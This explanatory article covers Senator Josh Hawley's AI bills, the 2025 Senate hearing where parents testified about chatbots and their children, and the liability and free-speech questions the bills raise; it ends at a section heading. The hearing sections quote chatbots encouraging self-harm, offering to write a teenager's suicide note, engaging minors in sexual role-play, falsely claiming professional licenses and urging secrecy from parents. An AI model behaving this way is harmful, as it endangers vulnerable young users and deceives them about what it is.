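# Josh Hawley's AI bills and Senate hearings on chatbots, children and AI risk

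## Who is Josh Hawley, and what did his 2025 inquiries into chatbots bring out?

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri since 2019, is one of the Senate's most persistent critics of AI companies. He chairs two subcommittees in the Congress that ends in January 2027. He held his 2025 hearing on chatbots in the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. In September 2026 he used the other, a Homeland Security subcommittee that mainly handles disaster management, for a hearing on AI agents that had hacked outside systems. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that his calls for regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. His usual partners on AI are Democrats.

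A subcommittee chairman can call a hearing, but a bill must clear many more steps to become law. The Senate first refers it to a committee, which may hold a markup, a meeting where senators amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. If the committee approves the bill, it goes onto the Senate's calendar and waits for the majority leader to bring it up. Most legislation then needs 60 of the 100 votes, which is why such bills need support from both parties, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The bill then goes to the House and, if it passes there, to the president. Bills that have not become law when the Congress ends lapse, and their sponsors must start again. Hawley will also lose his chairmanships then, since they belong to the majority party and Republicans are about to lose the Senate, as Newsweek's *Who are Josh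 Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports.

His main AI bills are these:

| Introduced | Bill and subject | Main partner | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act: would deny generative AI the 1996 liability shield for online services | Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| September 2025 | AI LEAD Act: product liability for AI systems | Dick Durbin (D-Ill.), the lead sponsor | Referred to the Judiciary Committee |
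| September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: federal testing of advanced models | Blumenthal | Sponsors pressing for a vote in September 2026 |
| October 2025 | GUARD Act: AI companions for minors | Blumenthal | Unanimous committee approval |
| February 2026 | GRID Act: data centers' effect on electricity bills | Blumenthal | Introduced |
| Fall 2026 | Liability for hacking by AI agents | Chris Murphy (D-Conn.) | Announced September 29, 2026 |

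The source for the committee vote on the GUARD Act is Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide*. Reports differ on whether the last bill had been introduced. On October 1, 2026, Roll Call called it upcoming, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, described it as already introduced.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

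The 2025 inquiry began with an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards," which the journalist Jeff Horwitz described on August 14 in Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025). It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

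The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child's attractiveness. In one sample of acceptable output, a chatbot told a shirtless eight-year-old that every inch of them was a masterpiece. The rules barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 in terms that implied sexual desirability. The rules also allowed chatbots to produce false medical information and to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

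Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, which makes it the firmest evidence in the affair. It shows what Meta's staff had agreed to permit, but not how often the chatbots did any of it. The standards included a note that they did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable output. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them. Meta did so only after Reuters asked about them. Stone's defense is odd, because the company's own lawyers had approved the document. He also conceded that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations with minors inconsistently, and the company declined to provide the revised rules.

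Hawley's letter of August 15, 2025, sent the next day to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced an investigation by the crime subcommittee into whether the company's AI products enabled harm to children and whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He set a deadline of September 19 and asked for:

- every draft and version of the standards;
- a list of the products they governed, with the methods for enforcing them, including what Meta does when it does not know a user's age;
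- safety reviews and incident reports that mention minors, sexual role-play, self-harm or medical advice;
- what Meta had told users, advertisers, regulators and Congress about the safety of minors;
- records showing who decided to change the rules, when and why.

He also ordered Meta to preserve relevant messages, including those on personal devices used for company business. His letter quotes its main evidence, Meta's rulebook, slightly inaccurately. It combines two examples into a single remark about an eight-year-old, whereas Reuters had quoted the "work of art" line as an illustration of the general rule on describing children. The examples are no less damaging to Meta when quoted correctly.

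AFP's *Meta probed over AI chatbot talk with children* (2025) reported that Meta, when asked about the investigation, repeated that its policies prohibit sexualized content about children. It is much less clear what Meta gave Hawley. The fullest account is a weak one, a November 2025 update on the blog of BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits. In *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, Werner (2025) wrote that Meta had produced some documents on risk assessments and safety reviews but had missed the deadline for full compliance, and that Hawley had hinted at subpoenas. Werner cites no letter or named official for this and quotes nothing from the documents. If Meta did hand over material, the material has not visibly changed the public case, which still rests on the rulebook that Reuters obtained.

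### Former employees testify about Meta

Hawley was already scrutinizing Meta before the chatbot story broke. In April 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who had written a book about the company, testified to his subcommittee about Meta's efforts to get back into the Chinese market. Meta disputed her testimony, which had little to do with chatbots or children.

On September 9 a different Judiciary subcommittee, on privacy, technology and the law, heard two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, chaired it. The two testified chiefly about children in virtual reality and about research on harm that they alleged Meta had suppressed. Meta denied suppressing it. A week later Hawley interpreted their testimony as showing that Meta "knows absolutely that its platforms harm children." Testimony about virtual reality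 may be evidence of how Meta treats inconvenient findings, but it is not evidence of what Meta knew about its chatbots.

### The hearing of September 16, 2025

Hawley had other witnesses for chatbots. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists five: Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia, who had each lost a son to suicide; a mother from East Texas who testified as Jane Doe; Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families; and Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association. All five testified under oath and filed longer written statements, including Raine (2025), Torney (2025) and Prinstein (2025).

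Doe and Garcia had sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, an app on which users talk with invented or imitated characters. Raine had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. None of the three families was there because of a Meta product, but Hawley used a leading question to connect Doe's and Garcia's cases to Meta. He read out Meta's rules and asked the two mothers whether the same had happened to their sons. He added that this was "a different company, but it's the same policy," and asked, "Fair enough?" Garcia agreed. Hawley produced no Character.AI document to support the comparison.

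Raine's son Adam was 16 when he died in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for homework, and his parents found the conversations only when they got into his phone after his death. In the passages Raine quoted, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where his family would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and added: "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." When Adam worried that his parents would blame themselves, ChatGPT replied that he did not owe them survival, then offered to write the suicide note. Raine also testified that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. That number is harder to interpret than the quotations, because Raine acknowledges that ChatGPT also displayed hotline information, so some of the mentions may well be attempts to direct Adam to help. His complaint is that ChatGPT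 continued the conversation regardless. Senator Amy Klobuchar likewise concluded that the system had recognized that Adam needed help and kept going.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14. She testified that Character.AI chatbots had drawn him into sexual role-play, posed as romantic partners and falsely claimed to be licensed psychotherapists, and she attached examples of the sexual messages to her written statement. On his last night he asked a chatbot what would happen if he came home to it right then. It answered, "Please do, my sweet king." Garcia said that her lawyers had read other messages Sewell wrote in the minutes before he died, but she had not, because Character Technologies claimed them as confidential trade secrets. The senators could not examine them either.

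Doe's son survived. She told the senators that he had downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's store listed it as suitable for ages 12 and up. Within months, she said, he had stopped eating and bathing, was having daily panic attacks and had begun to cut himself. She had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and he had no social media. Hawley displayed some of the messages on posters. In one, a chatbot said it had scars of its own and described the relief of cutting. Another blamed his parents for his self-harm, and a third discouraged him from showing them his injuries. Doe said that he had no earlier history of self-harm and first cut himself at the time of the first of these messages. By the hearing, he had spent six months in residential care.

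The most widely repeated detail of Doe's testimony was the figure of $100. In her opening statement, she said the company had forced the family into arbitration under a contract her son supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at that amount. When Hawley asked whether the company had "offered you 100 bucks," she said that was correct. The senators who spoke afterwards treated the $100 as a settlement offer, which is different from a liability cap in the terms of service. Belanger (2025) qualified the arbitration claim with "allegedly" in the headline, *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration*.

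The messages quoted at the hearing are strong evidence of what these products could produce in conversation with a troubled teenager. It was still an allegation that the products caused the deaths and injuries. Raine was certain that Adam would be alive had ChatGPT answered differently, and the timing in Doe's account also suggests a causal link. But the families and Hawley's staff had chosen the excerpts, and nobody spoke for the companies. The claims about motive are weaker still. Hawley said in his opening statement that the companies knew "exactly what is going on" and acted only for profit. The parents inferred the same from the products' design and executives' remarks, but none of them had seen inside the companies.

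The companies chose not to attend. Hawley had invited Zuckerberg, who declined, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI*. On the morning of the hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a statement on teenagers' safety. The company promised to try to detect which users are minors and to offer controls that would let parents set "blackout hours," according to FOX 13 News' *Parents testify before Congress about the danger of artificial intelligence*. Hawley held up the statement and dismissed it. Raine had already called OpenAI's earlier promises thin because the company had asked for 120 days to work on them. He wanted GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, taken off the market unless OpenAI could guarantee that it was safe.

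### What the two experts added

Torney provided evidence about Meta, which the parents could not. Common Sense Media and a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine had run tests in which adults used accounts that gave their age as 14. Meta AI gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations where testers plainly referred to suicide or self-harm. In one test, it planned a joint suicide with the tester. In another, it recommended weight-loss influencers to a tester who described a month of near-starvation. It also brought up suicide and disordered eating again, unprompted, in later conversations. Parents could not turn it off.

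In late August, Meta announced stricter training for chatbots used by teenagers. Torney said his researchers were still getting harmful answers on September 12, and again the night before the hearing.

Scripted tests show that a safeguard can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails for ordinary users. There is therefore some force in the objection that the testers were trying to make the system fail. Meta had made that argument in the spring, when the Wall Street Journal reported on sexual conversations between its chatbots and minors. A spokesman called the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical." But the prompts that Torney quoted were straightforward. One was a plain announcement of suicide, and a safeguard that misses that offers little protection. Torney adds that the Washington Post reviewed the tests and that journalists independently confirmed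 many of the results.

Prinstein argued from developmental psychology that adolescents are unusually sensitive to social approval while their self-restraint is still maturing, and that a chatbot that agrees with nearly everything they write gives them endless approval. Time spent with it also takes them away from other teenagers, from whom they would learn to handle disagreement. Decades of research tie the quality of those early relationships to later health, income and even length of life. The claims about human development are well established, but their extension to chatbots is mostly inference, as Prinstein acknowledged. He told Senator Katie Britt that researchers "need desperately more research" on long-term effects because the technology is so new, and he notes that several of the papers he cites are preprints or preliminary data. He argued that Congress had waited too long to act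 on social media and should not wait for the results of this research.

Two days later Hawley widened the inquiry. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) announced requests to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, as well as Meta, for all their communications about chatbot policies.

### How many children use these products?

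Hawley's letter to Zuckerberg of September 18, 2025 opened with the claim that "more than seventy percent of American children are now using AI chatbots." He repeated it when he launched the GUARD Act in October, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). He gave no source, but the number closely matches a narrower finding from a Common Sense Media survey that Torney had brought to the hearing. In that nationally representative poll, 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion, meaning a chatbot that simulates a lasting personal or emotional relationship with its user. A little over half used one regularly.

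According to the transcript, Torney rounded the figure up in his opening remarks to "three in four teens" who were "already using" companions. When Durbin questioned him, he said three in four *children* had used them. Hawley then also referred to children, but in the present tense. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, kept the survey's original wording in a letter to Meta, citing teenagers who "have used" companion chatbots. Murphy strayed furthest from it. At the GUARD Act's launch, he said that nearly 70 percent of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship." The survey figure cannot establish that motive, because it counts everyone who has ever tried one.

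Hawley's version is roughly right if "children" means teenagers and "using" means having used, since Torney also reports that seven in ten teenagers say they use some kind of AI chatbot. For children in general it is almost certainly too high. Prinstein says that over half of children above 13 and 10 to 20 percent of younger children use generative AI, though the second figure comes from an unpublished manuscript. His spoken claim that almost half of young children interact with AI every day also needs care, because in his written statement the figure refers to voice assistants.

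Another figure cited at the hearing, that only 37 percent of parents know their children use AI, comes from an older Common Sense report on generative AI in general. Torney cited it alongside the 72 percent figure for companions, and Britt repeated both figures as though they came from the same survey.

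## What would the GUARD Act change for children and for other chatbot users?

The GUARD Act is Hawley's most direct response to the parents who testified in September 2025. It would ban AI companions for anyone under 18 and require adults to prove their age before using one. It would also create two crimes for companies, one covering chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct and the other covering chatbots that push them toward suicide or violence. Users of general-purpose chatbots would be affected much less. They would see some notices in each conversation and, in most cases, would not have to prove their age.

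Hawley's original bill of October 2025 would have made every chatbot user open an account and prove their age. The Judiciary Committee replaced it in April 2026 with a version that lacks this age check, but much of the criticism still in circulation is about the original. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) prints both texts, with the old one struck out.

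### Which products count as companions?

A chatbot, under the April text, is software that accepts open-ended input and generates responses that its makers have not fully determined in advance. The definition leaves out software that gives only "contextualized replies" and also cannot respond on topics outside a narrow purpose. An AI companion is a chatbot that "simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user" and does at least one of these things:

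- it persistently responds in ways that suggest affection for the user or attachment to them;
- it "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user";
- it keeps up an identity, persona or character and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity."

The October definition depended on whether a company had designed its chatbot to encourage or facilitate friendship, companionship or something like therapy, while the April definition depends on what the chatbot does. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the bill but calls the new definition narrower. On the whole it is, though a company can no longer defend itself by saying it intended the chatbot only for another purpose, such as homework help.

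A role-play app like Character.AI is clearly a companion under the act, so users under 18 would lose access to it. Its characters are openly fictional and persist from one conversation to the next, and users return to them for simulated friendship or romance.

A shop's help bot is nearly as easy to classify. If it can only track orders and explain the returns policy, it is not a chatbot under the bill, so it cannot be a companion. But a bot built on a general-purpose model may also write poems on request, and then the exclusion no longer applies. The October text would have required a shop with such a bot to check the age of everyone who opened the chat window, while the April text requires only the notices. EFF worries that a bot trained to soothe angry customers could also count as a companion, but a court would have to read "emotional interaction" very broadly to reach that result.

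A general assistant with a memory and a warm tone is hard to classify. Suppose a 16-year-old uses one for chemistry homework and one evening tells it that her parents are divorcing and she cannot sleep. The assistant responds sympathetically, and a week later it asks how things are at home. This is plainly an interaction involving an emotional disclosure. Whether it makes the assistant a companion depends on the word "sustained," which could grammatically apply to both "emotional interaction" and "relationship" or only to "relationship." If it applies to both, one sympathetic exchange is not enough, though the follow-up makes this a closer call. If it applies only to "relationship," a single exchange might be enough.

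Companies must check users' ages at sign-up, but whether a product is a companion depends partly on what users later disclose. A cautious company could check everyone, which would restore the October rule in practice. Or it could train its assistant to change the subject whenever a user becomes upset. That would be a poor result for a bill that owes so much to the case of Adam Raine, who had confided in ChatGPT. Medill News Service reports that the bill distinguishes companions from chatbots like ChatGPT, but the text names no products, and it is far from certain whether ChatGPT would count as a companion.

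### Age checks, the ban and the notices

Every user of a companion would need an account. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment, and on that day companies would have to freeze all existing companion accounts. Owners would have to prove they were adults to get their accounts back. New users would face the same check at sign-up, and companies would have to repeat the check periodically.

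Under the April text, companies could check a user's age with an identity document, with age information that a bank, an operating system or an app store has already taken from an identity document, or with "any other commercially reasonable method" of identifying adults. A ticked box or a typed birth date would not be enough. Companies could hire outside firms to do the checking, but not firms from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. They could collect only the data they needed, could not sell or share it, and could keep it no longer than reasonably necessary.

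Anyone the check identifies as a minor would lose access, whether they are 7 or 17, and parents could not consent to an exception. The ban would apply only to users the check identifies as minors, so the protection for children would depend on how well the checks work. If a teenager got through with a parent's credit card, a company with a reasonable process would apparently not have broken the ban.

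The bill would require all chatbots to give notices to users of every age. At the start of each conversation, a chatbot would have to disclose that it is an AI system and not a human. It would also have to disclose, then and at "reasonably regular intervals," that it does not provide legal, financial, medical or psychological services and that people who need them should consult a licensed professional. It could not claim to be human or to hold a professional license. The rules don't exempt fiction, so they might prevent an adult from having a chatbot play a doctor in a story.

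### The two crimes and who enforces the bill

Both crimes would apply to all chatbots, including general assistants, and would carry fines but no prison term. The first is offering the public a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or describes such conduct to them erotically. The second is offering one that "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to commit suicide, self-harm, imminent unlawful violence or homicide. For either crime, prosecutors would have to show that the company knew what its chatbot was doing or recklessly disregarded it.

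These crimes would cover only some of the conduct that Hawley's inquiry uncovered. The sexual role-play that Megan Garcia described could well fall under the first crime. Most of the "romantic or sensual" conversation that Meta's rulebook allowed would not, because the April text ties the offense mainly to a list of explicit acts in existing federal law. The October version of the second crime also covered a chatbot that "encourages" or "promotes" suicide, which the April text leaves out. ChatGPT's offer to write Adam Raine's suicide note looks like encouragement, but prosecutors would find it harder to prove that ChatGPT solicited or induced his death. The narrower verbs are probably easier to defend on free speech grounds, but they exclude some of the conduct that prompted the bill.

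The main changes between the two versions are these:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and age checks | All chatbots | AI companions only |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Sexual-content crime | Offering a chatbot that poses a risk of soliciting, encouraging or inducing minors | Offering a chatbot that actually engages minors in explicit conduct or shows or describes it to them |
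| Violence crime | Victims of any age; includes "encourages" and "promotes" | Minors only; "solicits, induces, or coerces" |
| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Attorney General's rules | Any that are necessary | No new requirements that the bill does not expressly authorize |
| Attorney General's subpoena power | Yes | No |

The US Attorney General could sue companies that broke the ban or the rules on age checks or notices, and seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. State attorneys general could also sue, but only for an injunction ordering the company to stop. The bill gives them no power to investigate or bring criminal cases, although the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, claims it does. EFF, which opposes the bill, also overstates the states' role when it writes that both federal and state officials would enforce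 the fines. The bill gives families no right to sue.

States could still enforce their own chatbot laws if those laws were at least as protective as the federal one. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted from such laws. Federal rules would matter most in the states that grant those exemptions.

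The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that publishes Ambrose's work, would prefer that federal law override state law (preemption). In *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), ITIF complains that the "newly amended" bill leaves a patchwork of state rules in place. This describes the effect fairly, but the amendment did not cause it, since the October text contained the same clause.

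### Which objections survive the amendment?

Privacy was the industry's main complaint. Just before the committee vote, NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, warned in *Senate Judiciary Should Oppose Digital ID Mandate for Chatbots* that companies would have to collect identity data in "honeypots" for criminals. That concern still applies to companion chatbots. NetChoice also claimed, wrongly, that companies would have to verify users again at every use. Both versions of the bill call for periodic checks. Supporters can point to the bill's limits on collecting, keeping and sharing data, and to a new provision that lets companies rely on a check an app store has already made. Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted for the bill but still had "questions and concerns" about privacy, according to Mollenkamp in *Ban on kids' companion chatbots advanced by Senate committee*.

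Other critics worry most about adults who want to stay anonymous. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, asked in RealClearWire's *Senate’s Rush To Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026) whether someone trapped in an abusive relationship would still seek a chatbot's advice if they had to identify themselves first. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Medill that everyone who used a chatbot would have to pass an age check.

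Huddleston and Coleman were both describing the October bill. This is more understandable in Huddleston's case because, as Roll Call reported, the committee released the amendment only after the meeting where members adopted it. Coleman was writing a week later and still cited the $100,000 penalty. Under the April text, the person in his example could consult a general assistant without showing identification, as long as the assistant was not a companion. But an account of abuse is clearly an emotional disclosure, so the amendment only partly answers his objection.

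EFF earlier warned that teenagers might lose homework help, customer service and even search engines, and its *The GUARD Act Isn’t Targeting Dangerous AI* (2026) repeated the warning about customer service. Those warnings were reasonable given the bill's text before it was amended. EFF now concedes that the amendment addresses some of its broadest concerns, and its remaining objections are stronger. Millions of Americans lack current identification or an account at a major bank. Faced with fines of $250,000 and an uncertain definition, a small developer may find it safest to shut out minors altogether or disable conversational features. Hawley answers charges of overreach by calling the bill a "targeted, tailored effort," a description that fits the age checks much better than it fits the phrase "emotional disclosures."

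The amendment did not address the objection that AI companions can be good for children. ITIF argues that they can serve as tutors, coaches or a low-pressure way to practice social skills, and that parents should decide whether their children use them. It also asserts, without evidence, that most young people treat them as tools and do not mistake them for friends. EFF gives the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a younger child.

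The bill's supporters reply that companions are unlike earlier products and that children need real relationships. Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, makes that argument in *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), from Rep. Foushee's office. The Tech Oversight Project notes that Character.AI already limits minors' access, which suggests that the ban is workable. The mother who testified as Jane Doe had used parental controls, and they had not protected her son. But one case cannot show that better controls would fail, and the critics are right that a ban for everyone under 18 takes no account of maturity.

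### Free speech and the Supreme Court's ruling on age checks

Coleman also argues that the bill would censor lawful speech and force chatbots to deliver government messages. His objection to the words "encourage" and "promote" is out of date, but his objection to compelled notices still applies to the April text. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks the government would have a strong chance in court. He told Medill that companies have a more "diluted" speech interest in a chatbot's output than social media companies have in what they host.

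The most relevant precedent is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The challengers wanted the Court to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. The majority chose intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that minors have no right to such material, so a state may keep it from them, and that asking for proof of age is an ordinary way to do so. He considered the burden on adults incidental.

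After *Paxton*, nobody can plausibly argue that an age check is unconstitutional merely because adults must pass it too. The decision would help the government most with companions that mainly offer sexual content. But it covers only speech that the state may withhold from minors, and much of what companions produce is not that kind of speech. The GUARD Act makes no distinction between sexual and non-sexual companions. Precedent is less favorable to the government on ordinary speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, and *Paxton* did not overrule it. *Paxton* also did not decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech or whether Congress can compel the bill's notices.

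NetChoice has already sued over age-verification laws in several states and blocked some of them, at least temporarily, so a challenge to the GUARD Act would be likely. The April text adds a severability clause, which would keep the crimes and the notices in force if a court struck down the ban.

### From a 22–0 vote to an uncertain end

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026) records that the committee adopted Hawley's amendment by unanimous consent on April 30 and then approved the bill 22–0. Members agreed less than that vote suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, voted for the bill but immediately called for changes, citing a Texas school that teaches with AI. Days earlier, he and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had introduced a rival bill, the CHATBOT Act. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, also voted yes and in June became the lead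 cosponsor of another rival bill.

The committee reported the bill on May 11, and it went onto the Senate's calendar with 19 cosponsors. Hawley demanded that Majority Leader John Thune hold an immediate vote and threatened to force one, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. Moore and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, had introduced a House version on the day of the committee vote. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), uses the October wording, including age checks for all chatbots. If both chambers passed their bills as they stand, they would still have to settle the question the Senate committee's amendment was meant to resolve.

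The rivals rely more on parents:

- Cruz's CHATBOT Act would require family accounts for children under 13 and make them optional for teenagers. Parents could set time limits and read conversation logs. Mollenkamp reports that it would not require age verification.
- The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Schiff, would set federal rules on safety, privacy and parental controls, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
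- A July bill from Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from romantic interactions with children, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports.

On June 29 the House passed the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety, by 267 to 117. It would require parental controls for AI chatbots and let states pass stricter laws, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Several senators objected because it left out a "duty of care," a legal obligation on platforms to prevent harm to minors. On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, responded with four proposals of its own on addictive design and AI chatbots, as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports.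 The GUARD Act now competes with the House package and with bills from a second Senate committee.

No Senate floor vote on the GUARD Act had been reported by early December 2026. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably afterwards too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). The annual defense bill is one of the last routes for online safety legislation this session. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that senators have attached a different bill to it, written by Hawley and Durbin, that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms. The article does not mention the GUARD Act, which will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January.

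## Who could sue an AI company under Hawley's liability bills, and for what?

Families who blame a chatbot for a child's death or injury can already sue the company that made it under state law, as Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine did. Two unsettled questions are obstacles to these suits: whether Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for other people's content, also covers text that a chatbot writes, and whether a chatbot counts as a product. Hawley's 2023 bill would have settled the Section 230 question. The AI LEAD Act, his bill with Durbin, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court. A newer proposal with Murphy deals with AI agents that hack.

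### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot's maker?

Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It does not protect anyone even partly responsible for creating that information. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so on the most natural reading the law does not protect its maker. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, and Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the law, have taken the same view. Companies can reply that a model only recombines other people's text in response to a user's prompt. The Court decided *Gonzalez* without ruling on Section 230, which left the question open.

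The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in June 2023, would have removed Section 230 immunity for any claim or charge over conduct involving the use or provision of generative AI. That wording covered much more than chatbots, so a social network with an AI tool for drafting posts might have lost its protection for posts that users wrote with it. The bill created no new right to sue, so claimants would still have had to show that the company broke some other law.

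In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected, arguing that it would hold back American AI development, and the bill never got a vote.

### What the families' lawsuits settled

Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to words and ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against two mushroom pickers who were poisoned after relying on a published guide, because the guide's contents were not a product. A chatbot's maker can likewise argue that the chatbot's output is not a product.

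In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. She treated the company's Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment. Google remained a defendant because Garcia alleged that it had supplied part of the technology.

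The ruling encouraged other families, but it carries little weight as precedent. It came from one trial judge, who had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and it binds no other court. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle on undisclosed terms with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, before a jury had heard the evidence or an appeals court had reviewed Conway's reasoning.

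Adam Raine's parents raised the same issues about ChatGPT in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025. They claim defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, blamed his misuse of it in breach of its terms, and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also listed Section 230 among its defenses. Conway's ruling in Garcia's case doesn't show how a court would treat that defense, because Character Technologies did not rely on it in its motion to dismiss.

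### What a claimant would have to prove under the AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), numbered S. 2937, would make a developer liable to anyone who proves one of these things:

- **Careless design:** the developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system, and this caused the harm.
- **Inadequate warnings:** the developer did not take reasonable care to give proper instructions or warnings, and this caused the harm.
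- **A broken promise:** the developer made a specific claim about the system, the system did not live up to it, and the failure caused the harm.
- **A dangerous defect:** the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used it, or misused it in a foreseeable way.

Strict liability applies only to the dangerous defect claim, under which a developer would have to pay even if it had "exercised all possible care." This seems to be the most powerful of the four claims, and a gap in the drafting may make it stronger. Someone who alleges careless design must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The bill does not clearly impose that requirement on the strict liability claim, and it never defines a "defective condition." A competent lawyer would therefore bring both claims, and the court would have to decide how they differ.

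Several provisions are suited to how AI works. "Design" includes the choice of training data, testing, fine-tuning and "unexpected skills or behaviors," so a developer could not avoid liability by arguing that nobody programmed the chatbot to discuss suicide. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, which matters when neither side can explain exactly why a model produced a sentence. Developers would not have to warn users of obvious risks, but the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a minor.

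The bill's list of harms includes financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, whereas product liability suits traditionally require physical injury or damage to property. Someone a chatbot falsely accused of a crime could therefore try to sue under the bill.

If a system violates a safety statute that applies to it, the bill treats the system as defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses. Complying with the statute helps a company's defense but does not guarantee that it wins. Hawley's GUARD Act gives families no right to sue, but if both bills passed and a court regarded the GUARD Act as a product safety law, a family could use a missing age check as proof of a defect.

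### Who may sue, and when

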